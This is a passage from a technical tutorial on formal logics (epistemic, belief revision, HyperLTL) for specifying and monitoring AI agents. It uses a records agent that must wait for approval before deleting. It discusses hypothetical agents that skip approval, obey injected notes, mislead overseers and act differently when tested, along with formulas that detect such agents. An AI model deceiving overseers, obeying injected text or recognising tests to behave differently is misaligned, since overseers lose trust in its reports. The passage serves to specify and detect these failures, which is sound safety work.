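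In all these logics the atoms are fixed, so a requirement about every record in a database needs a separate formula for each record. *Interactions between Knowledge and Time in a First-Order Logic for Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2014) extends the axioms to formulas with "for every" and "for some", but allows at most one free variable in the scope of each temporal or epistemic operator. We can therefore write "for every record, if the agent deletes it at the next step, the agent knows that someone has approved its deletion", but we cannot quantify over both the person and the record from outside the knowledge operator in "the agent knows that this person approved the deletion of this record".

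### What an overseer can find out

The agent whose knowledge we specify need not be the one that acts. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, consider an observer with perfect recall and a clock who sees some atoms but not f, which marks a fault. Their formula for bounded diagnosis, in the notation for deadlines used above, is:

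G(f → F≤D K_a O f)

The formula requires that whenever a fault f occurs, the observer a knows within D steps that one has occurred. If f marks a violation of the rules and a is an overseer, it requires the overseer to know of any violation within D steps.

Bollig and colleagues prove that this formula holds if and only if one can build an alarm that never goes off falsely and is on from D steps after any fault onward. If the formula holds, the alarm can go off when K_a O f becomes true. This alarm is never false, because only true things can be known, and it stays on, because the observer does not forget. Conversely, if a reliable alarm goes off, every history that looks the same to the observer must contain a fault, so the observer knows that a fault has occurred.

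Three of their systems show what can go wrong. The observer can see the atoms p and r, and in a run without a fault it sees p forever.

| System | What the observer sees if a fault occurs | When the observer knows |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | p forever | never |
| M2 | p, except at the step of the fault | immediately, so D = 0 |
| M3 | p for some time after the fault, then r forever | eventually, but within no fixed D |

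M3 satisfies G(f → F K_a O f), "always, if a fault occurs, the observer eventually knows that one has occurred". Since p can continue for any number of steps before r appears, no bound D on the delay holds. An overseer who has to intervene before harm becomes irreversible needs the bounded formula. In M2, an observer without memory would know of the fault for only one step.

Suppose the overseer has a clock but sees only the records agent's deletions. Let f be del ∧ ¬Y told, "the agent deletes a record, and no approval had reached it at the previous step", and call a deletion premature when f holds. A refused request takes three steps and returns the agent to idle, so a first deletion at step 2, 5 or 8 must be premature, while one at step 3, 6 or 9 must come after the agent has heard of the approval. The same calculation works for later deletions, starting from the agent's return to idle,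 so the overseer knows of every premature deletion immediately. Without a clock, the overseer never knows of any. The inference also depends on the model's timing being correct. If the agent can stay at s4 for an extra step, a first deletion at step 6 may be of either kind.

When several overseers each see only part of what happens, we can replace K_a O f with K_a O f ∨ K_b O f to require that at least one of them finds out. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, a device tests itself when it is switched on. If it passes, it reports this on one of two channels, and if it fails, it sends nothing. Each overseer sees a different channel. If the test fails, neither ever knows, because neither can rule out a report on the other channel. But they have distributed knowledge of the failure, so they would find out if they pooled their logs.

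The opposite requirement is opacity, which protects a secret event sec from an observer:

G ¬K_a O sec

For a requirement such as "The observer never knows that the secret event has occurred," the cautious assumption is that the observer has perfect recall, because an observer with less memory can't know more about what happened. For a requirement that an agent must know something, such as G(X del → K_a ok), the cautious assumption is that the agent has the least memory it might have.

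This formula allows the observer to become certain that the secret event has not occurred. A stricter version, G ¬(K_a O sec ∨ K_a ¬O sec), means "the observer never knows whether the secret event has occurred". It suits a secret that is fixed at the start of a run, such as a vote. If the event cannot have happened by step 0, the stricter formula fails at that step, because the observer knows that the event has not happened yet.

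Some requirements combine knowing with not knowing. Raimondi gives the example of three cryptographers whose dinner has been paid for, either by one of them or by the US National Security Agency. They want to find out which, without exposing a colleague who paid. Each pair of neighbors flips a coin that only the two of them see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see match, and a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite of the truth. An odd number of announcements of "different" means that one of them paid. The requirement for the first cryptographer is:

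AG((done ∧ ¬p1) → (K_1 ¬(p2 ∨ p3) ∨ (K_1(p2 ∨ p3) ∧ ¬K_1 p2 ∧ ¬K_1 p3)))

Here done means that all three cryptographers have made their announcements, and p1, p2 and p3 mean that the first, second and third cryptographer paid, respectively. The formula means that at every reachable state, if done is true and the first cryptographer did not pay, then the first cryptographer either knows that neither colleague paid or knows that one of them did but not which one.

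## How can a specification speak of beliefs that may be false?

Suppose the supervisor refuses a request but the records agent believes it was approved. The knowledge operator K_a cannot express this error. Whatever an agent knows is true, so K_a ok ∧ ¬ok ("the agent knows that an approval exists, and none does") is a contradiction. To describe such mistakes, a specification needs a belief operator B_a that can apply to false statements.

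K_a φ requires φ to be true in every history the agent cannot rule out. B_a φ requires this only for the histories the agent considers plausible, which need not include the actual one. When the actual history is s0 s2, the agent cannot rule out s0 s1. A "trusting" agent, which assumes that the supervisor approves everything, considers only s0 s1 plausible, so B_a ok is true although ok is false.

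The usual logic of belief, KD45, keeps the other principles of S5, with B_a in place of K_a, but replaces the principle that knowledge is true with a weaker one:

B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ

The agent does not believe both φ and its negation. These principles make B_a(B_a φ → φ) valid, meaning that the agent believes that if it believes φ, then φ is true. This is because the agent has the same beliefs in every history it considers possible, and all of those beliefs are true in those histories. So the agent can be wrong about ok, but it can never believe "I believe that an approval exists, and none does", and somebody else has to catch the error.

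Replacing K_a with B_a in an earlier requirement gives G(X del → B_a ok), which means "always, if the agent deletes the record at the next step, it believes now that an approval exists". The trusting agent satisfies this even on s0 s1 s5, where it has heard nothing. The formula requires the belief but does not restrict how the agent forms it.

### Revising a belief

At s2, the trusting agent attempts the deletion, the gate blocks it, and the agent sees ref. Suppose the agent revises its beliefs by crossing out the histories that this observation contradicts. It took only s0 s1 seriously, and no continuation of that history shows a refusal at the next step, so no histories remain. Every statement is then trivially true in all remaining histories, so the agent believes everything, including that it deleted the record and that it did not. *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (van Benthem and Smets,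 2015) shows the same result in a two-state model.

Their remedy is to keep every history the agent cannot rule out and rank these histories by plausibility. B_a φ is true if φ is true in the most plausible ones. Conditional belief, B_a^ψ φ ("given ψ, the agent believes φ"), is true if φ is true in the most plausible histories in which ψ is true. The trusting agent ranks s0 s1 above s0 s2, so it believes ok, but given ¬ok it believes that the supervisor refused. When ref arrives, only s0 s2 s4 remains, and the agent believes what it was already disposed to believe in that case. Its error lasts one step, so the agent satisfies G((B_a ok ∧ ¬ok) → X ¬B_a ok), "always, if the agent wrongly believes that an approval exists, it no longer believes this at the next step".

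Requirements of this kind can set a looser deadline. Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, require a network of agents to regain accurate beliefs within a fixed time after a disturbance and to keep them for a minimum time. The paper uses "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably. This is harmless in prose, but a formula about recovering from an error must use the belief operator B_a.

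The ranking also provides a model for an older theory of belief revision, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. AGM requires an agent to accept the new fact and give up as few old beliefs as consistency allows. Under one of its postulates, Success, an agent that learns φ afterwards believes φ. Success fails for some statements about beliefs. "An approval exists and you do not believe it" may be true when the supervisor says it, but it becomes false as soon as the agent believes the first half.

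A message that permanently removes histories is "hard" information. If a message may be wrong or forged, the agent should treat it as "soft" information, which moves some histories up the ranking but removes none. The agent can then revise its beliefs if the message turns out to be false.

### When the truth misleads

Even true information can turn a true belief into a false one. Suppose an overseer finds that the agent has deleted a record, and does not know that there is a gate. The overseer considers three explanations, listed from most to least plausible:

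| Explanation | Did an approval exist? | Had the agent heard of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved the deletion | no | no |
| The supervisor approved it and the agent waited to hear | yes | yes |
| The supervisor approved it and the agent did not wait | yes | no |

The last explanation is true. At first the overseer correctly believes that the agent had not heard of any approval, but for the wrong reason. Then someone truthfully says that an approval existed. This rules out the first explanation and makes the second the most plausible, so the overseer now believes that the agent waited. The example adapts one by van Benthem and Smets.

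A belief is "safe" if it is true in the actual case and in every case the agent considers at least as plausible. The overseer's first belief was true but not safe. No true information can overturn a safe belief in a plain fact. *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (Baltag and Smets, 2016; first published in 2008) bases its logic on two operators, one for knowledge and one for safe belief.

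Suppose a specification lets the records agent delete only when it safely believes that an approval exists. An auditor with the full trace can check this requirement, but the trusting agent cannot tell whether it is complying, because it has the same information at s1 and s2 even though its belief in ok is safe at s1 but not at s2.

### Belief as high probability

We can also say that an agent believes φ if it gives φ a probability of at least, say, 0.95. This is natural for agents that work with statistics, but it lets an agent believe each of several statements without believing their conjunction. Suppose the supervisor approves each request with probability 0.99, independently of the others. For each of 300 requests, the agent then believes that the supervisor approved it. The probability that the supervisor approved all 300 is about 0.05, so the agent also believes that the supervisor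 refused at least one. KD45 does not allow this combination, because it requires an agent that believes each of 300 statements to believe their conjunction.

A threshold can also allow actions it is meant to prevent. With these numbers, an agent that never waits for a decision always meets the requirement "delete only if the probability of approval is at least 0.95". Without the gate, it would delete about one record in a hundred against the supervisor's refusal.

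Setting the threshold at 1 restores the principle that an agent who believes two statements also believes their conjunction. But the agent then can't use ordinary probability theory to update on a surprise, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. In *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision*, Baltag and Smets use Karl Popper's kind of conditional probabilities, which are defined even for such events. The formulas and proof rules for plausibility rankings also work with these probabilities.

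### Messages that change the model

The model so far fixes in advance what the agent observes after each history. Dynamic epistemic logic instead starts from a model of what agents know or believe at one moment and treats each message as an operation that turns this model into a new one. In its simplest version, [!φ]ψ means "after a truthful public announcement of φ, ψ is true". The announcement deletes every state where φ is false. For example, just after a request arrives, the agent considers s1 and s2 possible. Announcing ok deletes s2, so [!ok]K_a ok is true at s1.

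A set of equivalences lets us remove announcements from any formula. The one for knowledge is:

[!φ]K_a ψ ↔ (φ → K_a [!φ]ψ)

The agent knows ψ after φ is announced if and only if, supposing φ is true, it already knows that ψ will hold after the announcement. The version for belief uses conditional belief on the right-hand side, B_a^φ [!φ]ψ, because what an agent believes after a message depends on how it ranks, by plausibility, cases it may previously have considered implausible.

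Most messages to an agent are private. An event model describes them by listing the events that may be happening, giving each a precondition, and specifying which events each agent cannot tell apart. Suppose the supervisor's decision reaches the agent while an overseer sees only that a message was sent. The model has two events: "yes", with precondition ok, and "no", with precondition ¬ok. Only the agent can tell them apart. The update pairs each state with each event whose precondition is true in that state. An agent cannot distinguish two pairs if it could distinguish neither their states nor their events. Two of the four possible pairs survive, approved with "yes" and refused with "no". The agent now knows whether the supervisor approved. The overseer does not, but knows that the agent knows.

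If we repeat such updates, each sequence of events from an initial state becomes a history, and the result is a tree of histories with an indistinguishability relation. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues (2008), in *Merging Frameworks for Interaction*, work out this connection. They add a protocol, which says which sequences of events may occur, so that a fact can be true without anyone being allowed to announce it yet. At s1, for instance, ok is true, but the news can't reach the agent before the next step. Their theorem says that a history model comes from such updates exactly if it meets four conditions:

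- Agents have a clock.
- Agents have perfect recall.
- There are no "miracles": if an agent fails to tell two events apart after some pair of histories, it fails to do so after every pair of histories it cannot distinguish.
- Basic facts never change.

The records agent violates the last condition, since del becomes true and then false again. In extended versions of the update, events can change facts.

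Some logicians concluded from this theorem that dynamic epistemic logic can only describe agents with a clock. In *The synchronicity of dynamic epistemic logic*, Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel reply that the clock comes from the translation, which counts events. They give another translation, in which an agent does not notice an event that leaves its information unchanged. An overseer who sees the supervisor talking to the agent but cannot hear them notices that something happened, while an overseer in another building does not. An event model alone does not distinguish these cases, so whoever writes the specification has to say which case it describes.

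Names for states, called nominals, can also be combined with announcements. *A logic toolbox for modeling knowledge and information in multi-agent systems* (Hansen, 2011) gives a complete set of axioms for the combination. Its logic must allow a nominal to name nothing, because an announcement can delete the state that the nominal named.

### Beliefs that go out of date

A false belief can also begin as a true one. Psychologists use the Sally–Anne task to test whether children understand this. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. Most children over four answer "in the basket", while younger ones name the box.

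Braüner (2013), in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks*, turns the correct answer into a formal proof. Formulas are true or false for a person, and a nominal i names Sally, so @i moves the evaluation to her perspective. Let p(t) mean that the marble is in the basket at time t. Sally left after t0 and is back at t1. The proof runs as follows:

1. Sally saw p(t0), and people believe what they see, so she believed p(t0).
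2. She does not believe that p(t1) is false, because she was away when Anne moved the marble.
3. By a "principle of inertia", someone who believes that something was true, and does not believe that it has stopped being true, deduces that it is still true. Sally therefore deduces p(t1).
4. People believe what they deduce, so @i B p(t1), "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket at t1".

The marble's real position never appears in the proof, so a child can answer correctly while ignoring it. The proof does not show what goes wrong when a younger child names the box.

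Braüner also analyzes a task in which a child opens a candy tube and finds pencils. In one version, the child has to say what their mother would expect to find in the tube, and in the other, what the child expected before opening it. The same proof covers both versions, except that the nominal refers to the mother in the first and to the earlier time in the second.

The principle of inertia applies to agents that keep notes. If a supervisor could withdraw an approval without telling the records agent, the agent would go on believing *ok* once it had seen *told*. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, give the example of a calendar agent that checks whether someone is free and schedules the meeting much later in the conversation. They propose that a monitor require a fresh check before the agent schedules the meeting.

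### Lies and misleading truths

Belief operators make it possible to define lying, since a lie depends on what the speaker believes and not on what is true. In van Ditmarsch's *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), agent a announces p to agent b, and the announcement is:

- truthful if B_a p: a believes p
- a lie if B_a ¬p: a believes that p is false
- a bluff if ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p: a believes neither

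A truthful announcement can be false if the speaker is mistaken. The effect of a lie depends on the addressee, who may believe everything, reject whatever contradicts an existing belief, or revise that belief instead.

An auditor has to evaluate B_a at the moment a statement is made, because a lie can later become true, as a riddle in the same paper shows. Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3, and both know only that their numbers are one apart. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number. Bill says, "I know your number." This is a lie, because he still considers 2 and 4 possible. If Anne believes him, she wrongly concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. If she had 4, she could not have believed him, so Bill now knows that she has 2, and his earlier statement has become true.

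Van Ditmarsch leaves out intention, but many definitions of lying include it. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) compares several of them. One has the form C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p, meaning that a communicates p to b, believes that p is false, and intends b to believe p. Under this definition, a lies even if b does not come to believe p. Chiaki Sakama, Martin Caminada and Andreas Herzig, in *A Logical Account of Lying* (2010), also require an intention. They use "deception" for a separate case, in which the speaker says something it believes to be true in order to lead the addressee to a false conclusion.

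In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception in causal games, which model how agents' decisions affect one another. Agent a deceives b about φ if a intentionally causes b's decision, b believes φ although φ is false, and a does not believe φ. They define belief by behavior, so b believes φ when b acts as it would if it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false.

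The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception without referring to intention. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's and acts rationally on it, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. The receiver's belief need not be false. Applying this definition to an AI system still requires finding out what the system believes, because the definition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's.

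These definitions differ in two cases. In the first, the agent has deleted a record without waiting and tells the overseer "an approval existed", hoping the overseer will conclude that the agent had waited. In the second, the agent wrongly believes that the supervisor refused and tells the overseer "the supervisor approved", hoping the overseer will believe it.

| Definition | True but misleading statement | Lie that happens to be true |
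|---|---|---|
| Lying, van Ditmarsch | no | yes |
| Lying with intention | no | yes |
| Deception, Sakama and colleagues | yes | no, but it is a lie |
| Deception, Ward and colleagues | yes, if it influences the overseer's decision | no, because the overseer's belief is true |
| Deception, *AI Deception* | yes, if the agent stands to benefit | yes, if the agent stands to benefit |

A rule against lying, G ¬(say ∧ B_a ¬p), "the agent never says p while believing that p is false", therefore permits the misleading report. To forbid it, the formula must mention the overseer o:

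G ¬(report ∧ B_a ¬φ ∧ ¬B_o φ ∧ X B_o φ)

A specification can forbid any case in which the agent makes a report while believing φ false and the overseer, who did not believe φ, believes it at the next step. If φ is "the agent waited", this rules out the misleading report. Because the specification doesn't mention intention, it also forbids reports that the overseer misunderstands by accident. Checking it requires a model of how the overseer ranks the possible explanations.

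### Conclusions nobody has drawn

In KD45, as in the logic of knowledge, agents are logically omniscient. Suppose an agent has read that nobody may delete records less than seven years old and that a certain record is from last spring. The agent then counts as believing that it may not delete the record, even if it never puts the two together.

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern respond by adding an operator for the formulas an agent is aware of. The agent explicitly believes φ if it believes φ in the old sense and is aware of φ. This blocks unwanted conclusions, but the designer has to list the formulas, and the logic provides no rule for choosing them.

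In logics of bounded reasoning, an agent instead believes only what it can derive within a given number of steps or with a given algorithm, so these logics require a model of how the agent reasons. Braüner assumes only that people believe what they actually see or deduce.

How much omniscience matters depends on the requirement. If an agent may act only when it believes something, assuming omniscience makes the requirement too lenient, because the agent is treated as believing conclusions it never reached. Assuming omniscience is cautious when an observer must not find out a secret, because a real observer can work out no more than an omniscient one.

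### What does a language model believe?

For an agent built on a language model, B_a could refer to at least three things: the information in its context, a state that researchers read from its internal activations, or what it says. These can differ within a single run. Suppose a refusal is in the middle of a long context, a classifier trained on the activations outputs "approved", and the agent writes that it is still waiting for a decision. If the agent then deletes the record, it satisfies G(X del → B_a ok) on the second reading and violates it on the other two.

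There is evidence that such gaps are common. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) tested how well three small open models rank correct answers to factual questions above incorrect ones. A classifier that reads the models' activations ranked the answers better than the models' output probabilities did, by 40% on average. It sometimes ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This does not show that the models use the information when they act, because a classifier can pick up patterns that do not affect the output.

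A model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints in test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. According to *AI Deception*, some researchers nevertheless treat written reasoning as a stand-in for a model's beliefs and intentions.

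How B_a is read also determines what a formula can detect. If B_a refers to what the agent says, lying is impossible by definition, because to lie is to say something one does not believe. If B_a refers to the information in the context, it may violate KD45, because a context can contain contradictory documents.

### Three requirements on an agent's beliefs

Barke and Murali describe in English three belief requirements for agents and mark two of them as speculative. To write all three as formulas, let J_a φ mean that φ follows by fixed rules from what agent a has observed so far, with newer observations overriding older ones on the same matter.

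**Grounded belief.** The agent acts only on beliefs that its observable history supports:

G(X del → (B_a ok ∧ J_a ok))

The specification requires that, always, if the agent deletes the record at the next step, it believes now that an approval exists and its observations support this belief. The trusting agent violates this on s0 s1 s5, because it has seen only a request. The careful agent satisfies it, because it has seen told. Unlike K_a ok, J_a ok can be true when ok is false, for example if somebody forged the approval. But a monitor can compute J_a ok from the log without considering every other history.

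**Revision.** The agent gives up a belief once it has seen evidence against it:

G(J_a ¬ok → ¬B_a ok)

The formula requires that, always, if the agent's observations support that no approval exists, the agent does not believe that one does. An agent that revises a plausibility ranking meets this requirement whenever it treats its evidence as hard information, so the requirement tests whether a real agent behaves like the ideal one. This test requires measuring what the agent believes (B_a) separately from what its observations support (J_a). If B_a refers only to the information in the context, processed by the same rules, the two operators coincide and the formula can fail only if the rules support both ok and ¬ok. A weaker version, G(J_a ¬ok → ¬X del), avoids measuring beliefs. It requires that, always, if the observations support that no approval exists, the agent does not delete the record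 at the next step.

**Coordination.** Two agents commit to a plan only if each knows the plan and knows that the other knows it:

G(commit → (K_a plan ∧ K_b plan ∧ K_a K_b plan ∧ K_b K_a plan))

Here plan means that a particular plan is in force. Barke and Murali intend the formula to prevent failed handoffs, where one agent plans a task and another does something else. The formula covers only two levels of knowledge. Agents that must act at the same step need common knowledge, so for them we have to replace everything after the arrow with C_Γ plan, where Γ is the group of the two agents.

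## Which requirements compare several histories?

Suppose strangers can attach notes to the requests the records agent handles, and one note reads "urgent, do not wait". An agent built on a language model may treat such text as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. The agent's operators may therefore require that notes not affect what it does. We cannot tell from a single trace whether the agent meets this requirement. If a request came with a note and the agent deleted the record without waiting to hear of the approval, it may have obeyed the note, or it may never wait, whether or not there is a note.

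To see that no test of single traces will do, consider three agents that each handle one approved request per run:

| Agent | With a note | Without a note | Does the note make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | waits | waits | no |
| Hasty | deletes at once | deletes at once | no |
| Obedient | deletes at once | waits | yes |

Suppose a set P contained exactly the acceptable traces. The patient and hasty agents meet the requirement, so all four of their traces are in P. The obedient agent shares one trace with the hasty agent and the other with the patient agent, so both of its traces are in P. It would therefore pass too, even though the note determines what it does.

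*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) formalizes requirements that compare several histories by extending the notion of a trace property. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system meets it if all the system's traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system meets it if the set of all the system's traces is a member. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

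If an engineer removes some of a system's possible behaviors, a trace property that held before still holds, because every remaining trace already satisfied it, but a hyperproperty may fail. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit has only behaviors that the original allowed, but its output now depends on the secret.

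### HyperLTL and HyperCTL*

To write hyperproperties as formulas, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, give names to traces. Their logic HyperLTL has this grammar:

ψ ::= ∃π ψ | ∀π ψ | φ

φ ::= a_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | Xφ | φ U φ

The variable π stands for a trace, and a_π means "a is true on π". Given a set T of traces, the new truth conditions are:

- ∀π ψ is true if ψ is true whichever trace in T π stands for, and ∃π ψ if ψ is true for at least one trace in T.
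- a_π is true at point i if the label at point i of π contains a.

The other conditions are the same as in LTL, except that X and U advance along all the named traces together. CTL* also has quantifiers over paths, but they don't allow such comparisons. In AAφ, each A ranges over paths, but φ is evaluated only on the path given by the second A.

A HyperLTL formula has all its quantifiers at the front, while HyperCTL* allows them anywhere and lets them range over paths. In HyperCTL*, ∃π φ is true at point i if φ is true there for some path π that shares its history up to i with the most recently quantified path. This makes HyperCTL* more expressive. Suppose the records agent can stay at s4 after a refusal, and we add a second refusal state, reachable from s2, that leads only to itself. The set of traces is unchanged, because the agent could already produce ref forever, so no HyperLTL formula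 changes truth value. But AG EF idle, "from every reachable state, the agent can reach an idle state", was true and is now false. HyperCTL* can express this formula because it contains CTL*.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982 as a rule about secrets. It requires that the actions of users with a high clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. The same idea applies to the notes if untrusted content replaces the secret and the agent's actions replace the observations.

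Let In be the set of atoms for trusted inputs and Act the set of atoms for actions. We write same_P(π, π′) for "π and π′ agree at this point on every atom in P". The following formula adapts one by Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013):

∀π ∀π′ (X same_Act(π, π′) W ¬same_In(π, π′))

The formula means that, on any two traces, the agent does the same thing at the next step until the trusted inputs differ. Notes are not in In, so they may differ freely. The formula needs X because a label shows an action one step after the agent chooses it.

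The original records agent violates this formula even if nobody ever attaches a note, because at s1 it sometimes waits and sometimes does not. Generalized noninterference allows such free choices:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G(same_Note(π, π″) ∧ same_In(π′, π″) ∧ same_Act(π′, π″))

A weaker formula requires that for any two traces, there is a third with the notes of the first and the trusted inputs and actions of the second. If an agent satisfies it, whatever the agent can do with one note, it can do with any other. But the formula ignores probabilities, so an agent can satisfy it while skipping the wait in 1% of runs without the note and 99% of runs with it. This matters for agents built on language models, which sample their outputs. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, lists the model's randomness as a separate input, alongside the instructions and the untrusted text. If we treat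 randomness this way, we can hold it equal on both traces and return to the stricter formula.

A more basic objection is that a useful agent has to let untrusted content influence it. An agent that summarizes emails must write different summaries of different emails. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) therefore lets decisions depend on untrusted data, but only on the content relevant to the task. The formula can express this if atoms for the relevant content are added to In. Clarkson and colleagues treat a password checker similarly, comparing only traces that agree on whether the password was correct. Someone still has to decide which content is relevant for each task.

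Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, avoids writing such a policy for each task by comparing the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor, but its model ignores any instructions hidden in untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. Dongol proves that, on finite runs, this holds if the agent permanently loses every tool that injected text could cause it to misuse as soon as it first reads untrusted content. The proof assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The revocation rule is a trace property, G(fetch → G ¬tool), "always, if the agent fetches untrusted content, it never uses such a tool from then on". A monitor can enforce this rule by checking a single trace, and under these assumptions the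 rule guarantees relative security, which is a requirement about several traces.

### Acting alike in tests and in real use

A closely related requirement is that an agent acts alike whether or not someone is testing it. Let test be an atom that is true throughout a test and false throughout real use:

∀π ∀π′ ((G test_π ∧ G ¬test_π′) → (X same_Act(π, π′) W ¬same_In(π, π′)))

One requirement that compares several histories is "For any trace of a test and any trace of real use, the agent does the same thing at the next step on both, until the inputs differ." Suppose a version of the records agent waits for the supervisor's decision in tests but not in real use. Let In contain req, ok, told and ref, and let Act contain del.

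| Point | Test | Real use | Have the inputs agreed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | idle | idle | yes |
| 1 | req, ok | req, ok | yes |
| 2 | ok, told | del | no |
| 3 | del | idle | no |

The inputs agree through point 1, so the formula requires the same action in both traces at point 2. The agent deletes the record at point 2 only in real use, so the two traces together violate the formula. Neither trace violates it alone, because the patient agent could produce the first trace in both settings, and the hasty agent could produce the second in both.

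If we leave ok out of In, an agent that behaves the same in both settings can violate the formula, which is not what we intend. Suppose the supervisor approves a request in the test and refuses one in real use, and the hasty agent attempts both deletions. The gate blocks the attempt in real use, so only the test trace contains del. We must therefore either hold ok equal across the two traces, although the agent can't see it, or add an atom for attempts.

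Putting too much into In makes the formula too lenient. Suppose every test request names an invented customer, and the agent recognizes tests by these names. If the names are in In, the inputs of a test differ from those of real use as soon as a request arrives, and the formula allows any behavior from then on. In must therefore exclude whatever reveals that a request is a test. The person writing the specification has to decide, for each atom, whether a difference in its value would justify different behavior.

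How long the inputs must stay equal also matters. A simpler conclusion for the formula would be G same_In(π, π′) → G same_Act(π, π′), "if the inputs always agree, the actions always agree". The two traces in the table satisfy it because their inputs differ, with told true only in the test. But told is true there only because the agent waited, so the agent's own change of behavior caused the difference. With W, a difference in inputs permits different actions only if it comes before them.

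Timing can also cause false alarms. If the test environment responds one step later than the real one, the formula compares the wrong points. Clarkson and colleagues deal with this by letting the system pause at any step and comparing only versions of the two traces whose observable changes happen at the same steps.

Two finite logs are enough to show a violation of the formula, and nothing the agent does elsewhere can repair it. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty a safety hyperproperty if finitely many finite histories can always expose a violation in this way. An auditor can look for a violation by replaying a real request in a test. For an agent that makes free choices, we need a different formula:

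∀π ∃π′ G(¬(test_π ↔ test_π′) ∧ same_In(π, π′) ∧ same_Act(π, π′))

One formula requires every trace to have a counterpart with the same inputs and actions in the other setting. No collection of logs can refute this, because a missing counterpart might still appear in a later log, so checking it requires a model of the agent. An agent that can't recognize tests may satisfy either formula, regardless of how it would behave if it could recognize them.

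### Comparing paths and comparing knowledge

The knowledge operator K_a also compares histories, since K_a φ requires φ to be true after every history that agent a cannot tell from the actual one. Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) prove in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* that neither HyperCTL* nor CTL* plus K_a can express everything the other can, even on finite models. Their result assumes that agents have perfect recall and a clock.

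The knowledge logic cannot express this HyperLTL formula:

∃π ∃π′ (p_π U (p_π ∧ ¬p_π′ ∧ XG(p_π ↔ p_π′)))

If p means "the agent is within its budget", the formula reads "there are two runs such that the first stays within budget up to some step, the second is over budget at that step, and at every later step either both are within budget or both are over it". K_a can compare two histories up to now, but the rest of the formula is then evaluated on the second history alone, so no operator can compare how the two continue. For any formula of the knowledge logic, Bozzelli and colleagues construct two trees that differ in the label of one node. Only one of the trees contains such a pair of runs, but the knowledge formula has the same truth value on both.

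HyperCTL*, in turn, cannot express AXF K_a ¬p when agent a sees only its clock. Such an agent knows that p is false only if p is false at this step on every path. The formula therefore means "there is a step after the start at which p is false on all paths". If p is del, someone with only a clock can name a step when no deletion is taking place, whichever path is taken. For the records agent, step 1 is such a step.

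To express this, we have to choose the step first and then consider every path at that step. In HyperCTL*, a path quantified at the front of a formula is fixed before any step is chosen, and a later quantifier ranges only over paths that share the current history. With five variables we could say that for any five paths there is a step at which p is false on all five, but this is weaker, since the step may depend on the paths. The proof uses trees with more branches than a given formula has variables. Changing one label removes the only p at some step, but the formula's truth value stays the same because its variables can't cover every branch at once.

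Bozzelli and colleagues then extend HyperCTL* with past operators and a quantifier ∀ᴳ that ranges over all paths from the initial state, whatever their history. If Obs is the set of atoms that agent a can see, K_a φ on a path π becomes:

∀ᴳπ′ (H same_Obs(π, π′) → φ on π′)

In the extended logic, an agent on path π knows φ if φ is true on every path from the start on which the agent's observations have always matched those on π up to now. The logic can express everything that either of the other two can. It can also express distributed knowledge, for which the paths must match on what every member of the group observes. It still can't distinguish bisimilar models, so it would need names for states to tell the records agent with a backup from the one without.

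### Two meanings of "some path"

These results seem to contradict an earlier theorem. Finkbeiner and colleagues had proved that HyperCTL, an early version of HyperCTL*, can express everything in linear temporal logic with K_a, and Clarkson and colleagues stated the same for HyperLTL. Both sides are right, because their path quantifiers differ. In the earlier work, a formula may contain atoms that don't occur in the model, and these may take any truth values along a path. "There is a path π" then means that we can pick a path of the model and also mark any of its points with a new atom u. This is enough to express the requirement about a moment without p:

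∃π ∀π′ (XF u_π ∧ XG(u_π → ¬p_π′))

The condition is that we can mark at least one later point on π so that p is false on every path at each marked point. The mark fixes the step before ∀π′ ranges over the paths, which HyperCTL* cannot otherwise do. The general translation of K_a uses two new atoms, one to mark the points where the agent must have the knowledge and one to mark how far back the observations must match. Bozzelli and colleagues allow only atoms of the model, but they note that K_a becomes expressible if new atoms are allowed.

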